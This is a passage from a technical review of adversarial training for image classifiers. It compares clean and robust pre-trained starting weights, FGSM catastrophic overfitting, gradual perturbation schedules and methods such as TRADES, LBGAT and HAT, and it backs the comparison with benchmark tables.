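Singh and colleagues measured the effect of the clean start more directly. They trained each architecture adversarially for 50 epochs at 4/255, once from random weights and once from a clean model that had used the same ImageNet images. The architectures were ConvNeXt-T, a small vision transformer called ViT-S, which divides the image into patches, and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which is a mixture of the two designs. They also tried each one with a few extra convolutional layers at the input, called a convolutional stem. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack:

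| Network | Clean accuracy, random start | Clean accuracy, clean start | Robust accuracy, random start | Robust accuracy, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% | 69.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 64.2% | 69.1% | 37.6% | 42.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5% | 68.0% | 31.7% | 38.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 62.1% | 69.5% | 33.5% | 41.8% |
| ViT-S | 61.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% | 39.1% |
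| ViT-S with stem | 62.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 44.3% |

The clean start raised clean accuracy by 5 to 8 points and robust accuracy by 4 to 10. These gains are far larger than the one or two points that Allen-Zhu and Li, and Zhou and Pei, found on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that adversarial training on ImageNet is hard to start. Singh and colleagues note that some runs fail completely, and that a low clean loss helps a great deal early on. The networks with a clean start also had more training in total, and 50 epochs may be too few from random weights. The experiment therefore shows how much a clean model helps someone who already has one, but not whether clean training followed by adversarial training is the best use of a fixed training budget.

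A clean start also made it possible to use heavy data augmentation, which randomly distorts and mixes the training images. A ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed to train from random weights, but with a clean start the augmentation raised the robust accuracy of both versions of ConvNeXt-T by about 5 points. It did little for ViT-S. Extending the run from 50 to 300 epochs then helped every architecture, and ConvNeXt-T with the stem reached 72.7% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy. The clean accuracy of the three small networks with stems fell from 79% to 81% before adversarial training to 70% to 73% after 300 epochs of it, an average loss of about 8 points.

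So ten epochs is not a general rule. On ImageNet, longer runs seem to give much higher clean and robust accuracy. Croce and Hein trained a ConvNeXt-T from clean weights for 16 epochs with a one-step attack and got 65.2% clean and 37.9% robust accuracy, while a 100-epoch run with the same architecture reached 70.7% and 46.2%. A large training set and heavy augmentation probably delay robust overfitting, but Singh and colleagues still used 4,000 separate validation images to choose the best checkpoint.

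The two groups disagree about whether a better clean model leads to a better robust one. Jeddi and colleagues found that adding images to the clean training raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 points on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues started from clean models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, and robust accuracy changed by less than half a point in either direction. The length of fine-tuning may explain part of the difference, since a network should retain more of its starting weights after ten epochs than after 50 or 300. The amount of extra data also differed greatly.

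### Catastrophic overfitting with FGSM

Replacing 7-step PGD with FGSM reduces the number of passes per epoch from eight to two, but the network can overfit to FGSM's own images, as Mądry and colleagues saw at a large ε. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to nearly 0% while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

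Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point could prevent the collapse, provided that the step was not too large. Their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, trained from scratch at ε = 8/255, include these:

| FGSM variant | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
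| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In both failed runs, the step normally moves every pixel value to the limit of its allowed range, so the network trains only on corners of the ℓ∞ cube. The other two variants also produce points inside the cube. Clean accuracy was as high in the failed runs as in the successful ones.

A random start does not always prevent the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that it fails at larger values of ε. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Rice and colleagues also saw a collapse when they trained for the full 200 epochs with a step size of 10/255. A step size of 7/255 prevented it, but the network then showed ordinary robust overfitting.

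The two failures look different in the training curves:

| Curve | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, test images | Usually steady or slightly up | Stays high |
| Accuracy under the training attack, training images | Keeps rising | Jumps up |
| Accuracy under PGD, training images | Keeps rising | Falls to almost zero |
| Accuracy under PGD, test images | Declines over many epochs | Falls to almost zero |

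Robust overfitting is therefore visible only on images outside the training set. Occasionally running PGD on a single training batch is enough to detect catastrophic overfitting. If accuracy on that batch collapses, the remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a smaller step or with PGD.

Zhao and Bagchi found FGSM much more stable in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two transformer networks, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, on five image datasets that were new to the networks, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At 8/255, no run collapsed, even without a random starting point for the attack. Compared with 7-step PGD, FGSM fine-tuning of Swin-B lost an average of 1.4 points of robust accuracy, gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy and took a quarter of the time. The difference in robustness was also small under AutoAttack, which they ran on two of the datasets.

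FGSM fine-tuning could become unstable at larger perturbations. When all the weights of Swin-B were updated on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects in 256 categories, overfitting began at 12/255. At 16/255, the best FGSM checkpoint had 24.5% robust accuracy, compared with 34.5% for PGD. Training only the output layer never led to a collapse, even at 32/255, but robust accuracy at that size was only 5%.

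Both networks started from weights adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255, and Zhao and Bagchi attribute the stability to these weights. When they trained a ResNet-50 from random weights with FGSM at 8/255, its robust accuracy fell almost to zero, but that run also used a different architecture. None of their runs started from a clean model, so their results don't show that FGSM is safe for a clean classifier at 8/255.

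Some evidence supports starting from a clean model at the smaller radius of 4/255. The one-step ImageNet runs by Croce and Hein and by Singh and colleagues both began from clean models and produced networks that withstood multi-step attacks. At 8/255, FGSM training that starts from a clean model needs a PGD check at least once per epoch, and 7-step PGD training is safer if there is enough compute for 80 passes per image instead of 20.

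## Fine-tuning for a new task from a model that is not robust

All of these procedures start with a classifier already trained on the right classes. A robust classifier for 100 types of aircraft can start from a clean backbone trained on ImageNet, but it needs a new output layer, which starts with random weights. If adversarial training uses the full ε from the first epoch, the network's accuracy may still be near chance after 50 epochs, even on unaltered images.

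### Why learning stalls

A network that ignores the image and gives each of K classes the probability 1/K has a cross-entropy of log K, whatever the attacker does. With 100 classes, that is 4.6. If the output layer starts to use a fragile feature, the correct class might get a probability of 50% on a clean image but 0.1% on the attacked one. The loss would then fall to 0.7 on the clean image and rise to 6.9 on the attacked one. Plain adversarial training uses only the loss on the attacked image, so the next updates would weaken the connection to that feature. A clean backbone has many useful features, but few survive an attack at full strength, so the loss can stay near log K for a long time.

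A clean classifier that already does its task has a trained output layer, so the gradient that reaches the backbone concerns features that matter for the task. A random output layer passes back a nearly arbitrary gradient, which may damage features that the task needs.

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is. They fine-tuned all the weights of six clean backbones: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-Base, the transformers ViT-Base and Swin-Base, and the image encoders of two CLIP models, trained to match images with captions. The five tasks were Caltech256 (everyday objects), CUB (200 bird species), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), Stanford Cars (196 models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 variants). Each run lasted 50 epochs, and the attacks used seven steps in training and ten in testing.

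They use the term "suboptimal transfer" for clean accuracy well below what ordinary fine-tuning of the same backbone achieves. It occurs even at small perturbation radii. For Swin and ViT, training at a radius of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and training at 4/255 lowered it by at least 10% on every task.

The start of learning was defined as the first epoch in which clean accuracy on the validation images exceeded 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning passes 5% almost immediately. With the perturbation bound held at 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Some runs in the study never reached 5%. The correlation between this delay and the final loss of clean accuracy was above 90%.

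A late start is harmful because the learning rate follows a falling cosine curve. Ignoring the warm-up, the rate falls to about 35% of its peak by epoch 30 and 16% by epoch 37. But the correlation doesn't prove that the delay causes the loss of accuracy. A larger ε could cause both, and a run that never passes 5% has a low final accuracy by definition. Removing the delay and seeing whether accuracy recovers is more informative.

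### Raising ε gradually

Ngnawé and colleagues do this by starting with ordinary fine-tuning and then raising ε in a straight line. If the target is ε_goal, the perturbation size in epoch t is ε(t) = α(t) · ε_goal, where

α(t) = 0 if t < T₁

α(t) = (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) if T₁ ≤ t < T₂

α(t) = 1 if t ≥ T₂

The schedule uses T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a target of 4/255, ε is zero until epoch 12, grows by 0.16/255 per epoch, and stays at 4/255 from epoch 37. Both settings come from an analysis of the early runs. On Aircraft, where Swin had the most trouble, ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11, and the average delay under a constant ε was about 37 epochs.

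For Swin on Aircraft, a constant ε of 4/255 gives 7.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% robust accuracy, where guessing would give 1%. The schedule raises these to 73.8% and 32.0%. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy with the schedule falls only slightly, to 31.4%.

This is the pair that supplied T₁ and T₂, so it may flatter the schedule a little. On the other hand, the learning rate and weight decay came from a search that used a constant ε, and the schedule simply reused them. The gains also appear on the other tasks. These are averages over the six backbones, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

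| Task | Constant 4/255 | Schedule to 4/255 | Constant 8/255 | Schedule to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4% / 3.5% | 69.2% / 29.8% | 2.6% / 1.8% | 64.8% / 20.5% |
| Cars | 25.7% / 14.2% | 82.4% / 45.3% | 4.7% / 2.5% | 77.3% / 28.5% |
| CUB | 47.2% / 23.6% | 77.4% / 34.6% | 19.5% / 5.3% | 70.2% / 17.4% |
| Dogs | 46.0% / 18.8% | 70.8% / 21.5% | 20.0% / 5.7% | 59.0% / 8.6% |
| Caltech256 | 65.4% / 43.0% | 81.0% / 48.9% | 50.4% / 25.7% | 75.5% / 33.6% |

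So the clean backbones contained what the tasks needed, but training at full strength from the start kept the network from using it. Robust accuracy is still low in some cases. At 8/255 on Dogs, the schedule nearly triples clean accuracy, but robust accuracy is below 10%.

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of backbone and task, at both radii. Robust accuracy was higher under a constant ε in 9 of the 30 combinations at 4/255, all of them on Caltech256, CUB or Dogs. At 8/255, there are three such cases in the results table, although the number given in the text is two, and in one of the three the difference is only 0.03 points. The largest gaps were about 5 points. For ConvNeXt on Dogs at 4/255, a constant ε gave 68.9% clean and 31.6% robust accuracy, while the schedule gave 78.4% and 26.3%. In these cases the network learned the task even without the schedule, so it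 had little to gain from an easy start, and the schedule left it only 13 epochs at full strength.

### Steep and shallow ramps

Other values of T₁ and T₂ move the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues varied them for Swin on Cars:

| ε is zero until epoch | Full ε from epoch | Clean / robust, 4/255 | Clean / robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (constant) | 60.2% / 31.9% | 6.5% / 3.2% |
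| 0 | 30 | 78.4% / 44.7% | 63.3% / 21.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2% / 29.5% | 4.2% / 2.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% / 48.6% | 74.8% / 26.0% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% / 1.4% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0% / 47.3% | 78.1% / 26.6% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% / 43.2% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% / 35.8% | 81.1% / 16.6% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 0.8% |

Reaching full strength at epoch 30 (T₂ = 30) works better here than the standard setting of T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. At 4/255, it raises robust accuracy by 4 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 2. At 8/255, it raises robust accuracy by 3 points with no loss of clean accuracy. These are test results for one backbone on one task, so T₂ = 30 is worth trying but may not be better in other cases.

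When ε switches abruptly from zero to its full value at epoch 12 or 25, the network's accuracy drops to near chance and doesn't recover in the remaining epochs. With the switch at epoch 5, the network avoids this drop at ε = 4/255, but its robust accuracy is lower than with a constant ε.

This is surprising, because adversarial fine-tuning of a classifier that already does its task is also an abrupt switch, and it usually works. The learning rate may explain the difference. Successful recipes for that case, such as the one by Jeddi and colleagues, start with a low learning rate. In the failed run, the cosine schedule still had the learning rate at roughly 86% of its peak when adversarial training began at epoch 12. Updates that large could easily erase what the network had learned. However, the switch at epoch 25 also failed, with the learning rate at about half its peak, so the learning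 rate can be only part of the explanation unless half the peak is still too high. Nobody has separated the effect of the learning rate from that of the switch itself by restarting the learning rate schedule at the switch.

Two variants are meant to avoid choosing the epochs by hand. An automatic version keeps ε at zero until validation accuracy stops improving (with a tolerance of 2% and a patience of five epochs), then raises it linearly until the end of training. On Swin and ConvNeXt, with three tasks and two radii, clean accuracy was about the same as with the fixed schedule, but robust accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower in all twelve cases, probably because ε reaches its target only at the end of training. For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, the automatic version reached 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy. The other variant draws a random ε between zero and the target in each epoch. It reached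 only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy in the same case, since large perturbations can come up early.

### Expected robustness

Robust accuracy at a single ε can't distinguish a classifier that fails only near the limit from one that fails as soon as an image changes at all. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore also report expected robustness, the average of robust accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target:

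expected robustness = (1/ε_goal) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_goal

Acc(ε) is the robust accuracy at size ε, so Acc(0) is clean accuracy. In practice they measure accuracy at every step of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, with A₀ to A₄ as the five accuracies, this gives

(A₀/2 + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄/2) / 4

The schedule achieved higher expected robustness than a constant ε in all 30 combinations at both radii. But this average can be high even when accuracy at full perturbation strength is low. A classifier whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% to 0% as the perturbation grows has an expected robustness of 45%. One whose accuracy falls from 50% to 38% has 44%, so it ranks lower even though it is the only one of the two with any protection at the target radius. ConvNeXt on Dogs is a mild real example, where the schedule raised expected robustness from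 50.6% to 53.2% but reduced robust accuracy at 4/255 by 5 points.

The measure also corresponds to an odd attacker, who picks a perturbation size at random and then finds the worst perturbation of that size. An attacker who is free to choose would always use the full ε. Expected robustness suits cases where the attack's strength is uncertain, and Ngnawé and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform average with weights that fit the application. With either weighting, it is best read alongside the clean and robust accuracies.

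### The case for a robust start

Before this work, several groups had concluded that the backbone itself needs adversarial training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 at 8/255 from three sets of starting weights: random, clean ImageNet and ImageNet weights adversarially trained at 4/255. The pre-trained networks got 60 epochs and the random one 120. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 10-step PGD:

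| Start | Caltech256 | CUB | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
| Clean | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Robust | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning from a robust model gave 6 to 9 points more robust accuracy than fine-tuning from a clean one on all three tasks. But starting from the clean model also worked, and on CUB the result was more than five times as robust as when starting from random weights. These results show that robust pre-training helps, but not that it is "indispensable to downstream robustness", as the paper claims.

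The TWINS method is designed to keep more of the backbone's robustness. It trains two copies of the network that share all weights outside the batch normalisation layers. One copy normalises with frozen averages from robust pre-training, and the other with statistics from the current batch. Each batch of attacked images is split between the copies and their losses are added, but only the second copy is used for testing. Over three runs on five tasks, TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 points and AutoAttack accuracy by about 0.5 points compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning, though robust accuracy fell on two of the tasks. The stored averages matter, since resetting them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

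The evidence against clean starts is much stronger when most of the backbone stays frozen. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared six ways of updating a network, including LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. Here are four of them for a Swin-Base at 8/255, again with clean accuracy before PGD accuracy:

| Weights updated | CIFAR-10, clean start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech256, clean start | Caltech256, robust start |
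|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.5% / 51.8% | 93.0% / 59.1% | 62.7% / 34.8% | 77.4% / 49.1% |
| LoRA matrices | 80.6% / 47.7% | 90.0% / 56.9% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 77.0% / 50.3% |
| Bias terms | 62.3% / 35.0% | 90.3% / 56.9% | 1.4% / 1.4% | 79.5% / 52.4% |
| Output layer only | 42.1% / 1.6% | 84.2% / 37.3% | 25.9% / 0.6% | 81.8% / 54.5% |

Training only the output layer of a clean network is very unlikely to make it robust, because a small change to the image can change the frozen backbone's features a lot, and the output layer can only weigh those features differently. A robust backbone's features change little, and on Caltech256, training only the output layer on top of one was both the simplest method and the most robust.

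Hua and colleagues also tested whether more pre-training data could replace robustness. With full fine-tuning on Caltech256, a ViT-Base from CLIP reached 37.2% clean and 5.3% robust accuracy. Clean ImageNet weights gave 52.8% and 25.9%, and robust ImageNet weights gave 71.0% and 36.7%. They concluded that a smaller robust model is a better starting point than a larger clean one. But they trained at a constant radius of 8/255. On the same task and at the same radius, Ngnawé and colleagues' schedule raised a CLIP ViT-Base from 23.0% clean and 7.3% robust accuracy to 70.7% and 33.7%, close to what Hua and colleagues got from robust weights. The training procedure therefore accounts for much of the poor CLIP results.

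A third method, AutoLoRa by Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, is based on the observation that the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses can point in opposite directions. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, it sends the clean objective through a LoRA branch and the adversarial objective through the robust backbone. Its worst results were with a clean backbone, which is a good reason not to use it on one. This is as expected, because AutoLoRa is designed to preserve robustness that a clean backbone doesn't have.

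### Training the output layer first

The random output layer is still a problem when the backbone is robust. Hua and colleagues propose Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI). They first freeze the backbone and train only the output layer on attacked images. They then adversarially fine-tune the whole network, starting from those weights.

With Swin at 8/255, RoLI raised average clean accuracy over five tasks from 76.3% to 84.0% and average PGD accuracy from 40.0% to 46.3%. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from Caltech256, where it rose from 49.1% to 55.4%, and Dogs, where it rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. On CUB it rose by only half a point. The Dogs result is unusual because the photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the backbone already suits them. The first stage alone reached 45.5% there, and the second added only 0.1 points.

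(RoLI also scored far above TWINS and AutoLoRa, which averaged 36.4% and 39.3% robust accuracy on the same tasks. Those two used a ResNet-50, however, and Swin with a random output layer already beats both.)

Training the output layer before fine-tuning helps, even on clean images. On Caltech256, Swin's robust accuracy was 49.1% when fine-tuning started from a random output layer, 52.9% from one trained on clean images and 55.4% from one trained on attacked images. Training on clean images was enough for more than half of the gain, which fits the idea that random weights in the output layer produce gradients that damage the backbone.

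The extra first stage is slow because generating the adversarial examples takes most of the time. Zhao and Bagchi found no significant difference between FGSM and PGD in this stage, so FGSM, the faster attack, is enough. In the second stage, PGD made the model slightly more robust.

Ordinary training takes little compute and can predict whether the output-layer stage will help. Hua and colleagues compared ordinary training of the output layer with ordinary training of all weights. When the two gave similar clean accuracy, adversarial training of the output layer also did well compared with full adversarial fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.896 over 51 models and five tasks.

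### Clean and robust starts with the same schedule

Ngnawé and colleagues also applied their schedule to robust backbones, which allows a fairer comparison. These are their results for ConvNeXt-Base at 4/255:

| Start and training | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, constant ε | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Clean, schedule | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
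| Clean CLIP, schedule | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Robust, constant ε | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Robust, schedule | 80.2% / 49.7% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

The schedule closes the gap in clean accuracy between the two ImageNet starts, but not the gap in robust accuracy. On Aircraft, the clean start with the schedule and the robust start with a constant ε have the same clean accuracy, but the robust start has 24 points higher robust accuracy. It also used less pre-training data, since the clean model was additionally trained on ImageNet-22k, which has many more images and classes. The exception is the CLIP model, pre-trained on about two billion captioned images, which beats the robust start by almost 6 points on Cars but trails it by 11 and 14 points on the other two tasks.

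When fine-tuning starts from a robust model, the schedule lowers robust accuracy, by as much as 12 points on Aircraft, probably because its first epochs don't include attacks. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of a robust Swin on clean Caltech256 images, its PGD accuracy at 8/255 was 0.2%, compared with 47.1% when they trained only the output layer on the same images. A dozen epochs of ordinary training can evidently destroy much of a backbone's robustness.

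### Forty backbones compared

In the largest comparison, a clean backbone came out ahead, which is surprising given these results. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 40 backbones on six small datasets, including Aircraft, Cars and satellite photographs. They trained each backbone with the plain adversarial loss and with TRADES, at a constant ε of 4/255. They tested each of the 80 combinations of backbone and loss under three procedures: 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, and 50 epochs of training only the output layer.

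With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a clean ConvNeXt-Base pre-trained on ImageNet-22k and fine-tuned with TRADES ranked first. The best robustly pre-trained model, also a ConvNeXt-Base, ranked ninth. With 5 epochs, the same clean model fell to 57th, and robustly pre-trained models ranked first through fourth. When fine-tuning changed only the output layer, robustly pre-trained models ranked first through eighth.

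The first and ninth places differ in more than robustness, because the robust ConvNeXt had seen only the smaller ImageNet. Five architectures allow a closer match, with clean and robust versions both pre-trained on the usual ImageNet. Their ranks after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning were:

| Architecture | TRADES, clean start | TRADES, robust start | Plain loss, clean start | Plain loss, robust start |
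|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 10 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 15 | 26 | 28 | 40 |
| ViT-Base | 35 | 41 | 43 | 46 |
| DeiT-Small | 75 | 25 | 51 | 37 |
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 45 | 64 | 36 |

ConvNeXt-Base does almost equally well from a clean or a robust start. The smaller ConvNeXt and ViT-Base do better from a clean start, while ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, a small transformer, do much better from a robust one. The TWINS experiments used a ResNet-50, so the two studies agree on that architecture.

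To rank the combinations, Heuillet and colleagues measured accuracy on each dataset for clean images, for images under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and for images with common defects such as blur and noise. On each of these 30 measures, a combination earns points for every other combination it beats. Only 6 of the 30 concern the ℓ∞ attack used in training, so a model can rank first without being the most robust to that attack.

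Counting wins can also rank a poor model highly when most models fail. An EfficientNet-B0 with a newly trained output layer ranked tenth of 80 with an average accuracy of 1.8%, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Attacks can't change a constant answer, so such a model beats any network whose robust accuracy is below chance. The top-ranked models in the two procedures that use less compute also had low accuracy. The best average over all 30 measures was 66% for 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, 30% for training the output layer alone and 26% for 5 epochs of full fine-tuning.

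### Why the studies disagree

The size of ε is one reason. Liu and colleagues trained at 8/255, as did Hua and colleagues, while Heuillet and colleagues trained at 4/255. Increasing ε reduces accuracy far more when fine-tuning starts from a clean model. With ε constant throughout training, doubling it reduced the clean accuracy of Ngnawé and colleagues' clean ConvNeXt-Base on Cars from 69.6% to 5.3%, while their robust one dropped only from 86.1% to 80.3%. But robustness inherited from pre-training is also limited. On Dogs, Hua and colleagues' robust Swin with a newly trained output layer had 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the radius used in its pre-training, and 30.9% at 8/255.

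The training budget has a similar effect. A clean backbone has to learn the task and become robust, and 5 epochs may not be enough to get past the initial delay. With 50 epochs it has time to catch up, and its richer pre-training can then help more.

Tuning may matter most. Heuillet and colleagues tuned the settings separately for every combination and allowed different learning rates for the backbone and the output layer. A new output layer can then learn quickly while the backbone changes slowly, which should reduce the damage from the output layer's random initial weights. All ten of their highest-ranked combinations used TRADES, whose loss includes a term on clean examples that the output layer can learn from in the first epoch. Ngnawé and colleagues used the plain loss, chose settings by clean accuracy and limited the search to 30 minutes.

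Different studies can get very different results when they start from a clean model. On CUB at a constant ε of 8/255, Liu and colleagues got 53.3% clean and 19.7% robust accuracy from a clean ResNet-50. Ngnawé and colleagues got 30.9% and 8.3% at the same constant ε, and 59.5% and 8.7% with their schedule. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different optimisers, clean weights and attacks, and Liu and colleagues reported the better of two runs. Still, a constant ε with good settings gave more than twice the robust accuracy of the schedule, so a better learning rate might also fix some of the failures that the schedule fixes.

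### Which start to choose

A robust backbone is the only sensible choice if most of the backbone has to stay frozen or there is time for only a few epochs. It is also the safer choice at 8/255, and for a ResNet-50 at either radius. Training should start with the output layer, using FGSM to save time, and then move to the whole network at a constant ε. A schedule that begins with clean images makes sense here only if clean accuracy matters more than robust accuracy.

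Most public backbones are clean, so there is often no robust version of the architecture someone needs. In that case it is best to update all the weights for about 50 epochs, starting from a ConvNeXt pre-trained on a large dataset if the architecture is not fixed. Separate learning rates for the backbone and the output layer are worth trying, as is TRADES. If clean validation accuracy is still near chance after ten epochs, the run has stalled, and the remedy is to restart with ε at zero for the first 12 epochs and then raise it gradually to full strength by epoch 30 or 37.

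At ε = 4/255 with a full training budget, the better starting model depended on the dataset. A robust ConvNeXt gave much higher robust accuracy on Aircraft, and a CLIP ConvNeXt gave the highest on Cars. Anyone with both kinds of backbone should fine-tune one of each and compare them on validation images, using the attack and ε that the finished classifier must withstand.

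## Ways to lose less clean accuracy

Lowering ε, or the weight β in TRADES, recovers some clean accuracy but reduces robust accuracy. Other methods aim to raise clean accuracy without this reduction. Some change the loss so that training stops moving the decision boundary where moving it achieves little. Others restrict which weights can change, or average the weights of several networks.

Researchers tested most of these methods on networks trained from random weights, so the gains may not carry over to fine-tuning a clean pre-trained classifier. Unless stated otherwise, robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack with ε at or very close to 8/255.

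### Following a clean model's outputs

Plain adversarial training gives the network only the correct label for each attacked image. A clean classifier's logits carry more information. For a photograph of a dog that looks a little like a cat, the "cat" logit is higher than the "truck" logit. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, trained a robust network to reproduce such logits under attack:

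loss = MSE( R(x′), G(x) )

G(x) is the logits of a clean network, the guide, on the unaltered image. R(x′) is the robust network's logits on the attacked image, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits. The robust network learns only from the guide's logits, without labels.

A fixed guide may be hard to imitate, because some of its logits depend on features that an attacker can reverse. In the "learnable" version, LBGAT, the guide therefore trains at the same time:

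loss = MSE( R(x′), G(x) ) + CE( G(x), y )

CE is the cross-entropy. The first term now changes both networks, so it also moves the guide towards logits that the robust network can produce under attack. The second term keeps the guide accurate. In the experiments, the robust network was a WideResNet-34-10 and the LBGAT guide was a much smaller ResNet-18. Both started from random weights. The guide adds little computation because each image passes through it once and through the large network eleven times.

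Cui and colleagues also added the TRADES penalty to LBGAT, with weight β:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.80% / 0% | 78.76% / 0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% / 48.11% | 62.37% / 22.24% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% / 52.64% | 56.50% / 26.87% |
| LBGAT, β = 0 | 88.22% / 52.86% | 70.03% / 27.05% |
| LBGAT, β = 6 | 81.98% / 53.14% | 60.43% / 29.34% |

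(The 0% figures for ordinary training come from a 20-step PGD attack.)

LBGAT with β = 0 has 3.3 points more clean accuracy than TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points more on CIFAR-100, at almost the same robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, this shrinks the loss of clean accuracy from 22 points to under 9. Lowering β in TRADES could not have done this, since TRADES with β = 1 has lower robust accuracy than LBGAT on both datasets and lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

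A weak baseline accounts for part of the CIFAR-10 gain. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, trained the same architecture with the plain adversarial loss and got 87.02% clean and 53.98% robust accuracy. LBGAT is about a point better on clean images and a point worse under attack. On CIFAR-100, their plain network reached 62.20% clean and 28.66% robust accuracy, so LBGAT still has almost 8 points more clean accuracy, with 1.6 points less robust accuracy. The method seems to help most when there are many classes, perhaps because the guide has more similarities between classes to pass on.

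When Cui and colleagues added the usual cross-entropy loss on attacked images, accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.55% to 55.50%, and clean accuracy barely changed. The guide has to be a separate network. Sharing the convolutional weights between the two networks, with separate batch normalisation, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.03% to 64.89% and robust accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%.

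A clean classifier can serve as a fixed guide for training a robust network. On CIFAR-100, using an ensemble of two large clean networks as the guide raised clean accuracy from 60.90% with plain adversarial training to 67.72%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 27.46% to 30.20%. LBGAT was less accurate on clean images (66.29%) but more robust (34.30%). The robust network started from random weights in all these runs. Zhou and Pei's method, which uses a similar loss, gained only about one point from clean starting weights.

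### Helper examples

Adversarial training can push the boundary much further than ε, as it did in the linear example. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) reports that this happens in deep networks along certain adversarial directions, and that the excess margin lowers clean accuracy. The paper's method, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled images beyond the perturbation set to keep the boundary from moving too far.

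The helper image lies in the same direction as the attacked image x′, but twice as far from the original:

helper = x + 2(x′ − x)

If the attack raises a pixel value from 120 to 128, the helper has 136 there. Its label is whatever a clean model predicts for x′, and the loss is

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x), f(x′) ) + γ · CE( f(helper), clean model's answer on x′ )

The first two terms are TRADES. Suppose the original image shows a frog and the clean model classifies x′ as a deer. The TRADES terms reward predicting "frog" at x′, while the last term rewards predicting "deer" at the helper, so the best place for the boundary is between x′ and the helper, at one to two times the size of the perturbation. But the clean model may still classify x′ as a frog, because the attack targets the network being trained. The last term then rewards predicting "frog" at the helper too, which pushes the boundary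 further out.

HAT needs a clean model, but only to supply these labels, and the robust network doesn't inherit its weights. In a comparison on WideResNet-34-10 by Yang, Kong and Kim, averaged over three runs, the benefit was small and depended on the dataset:

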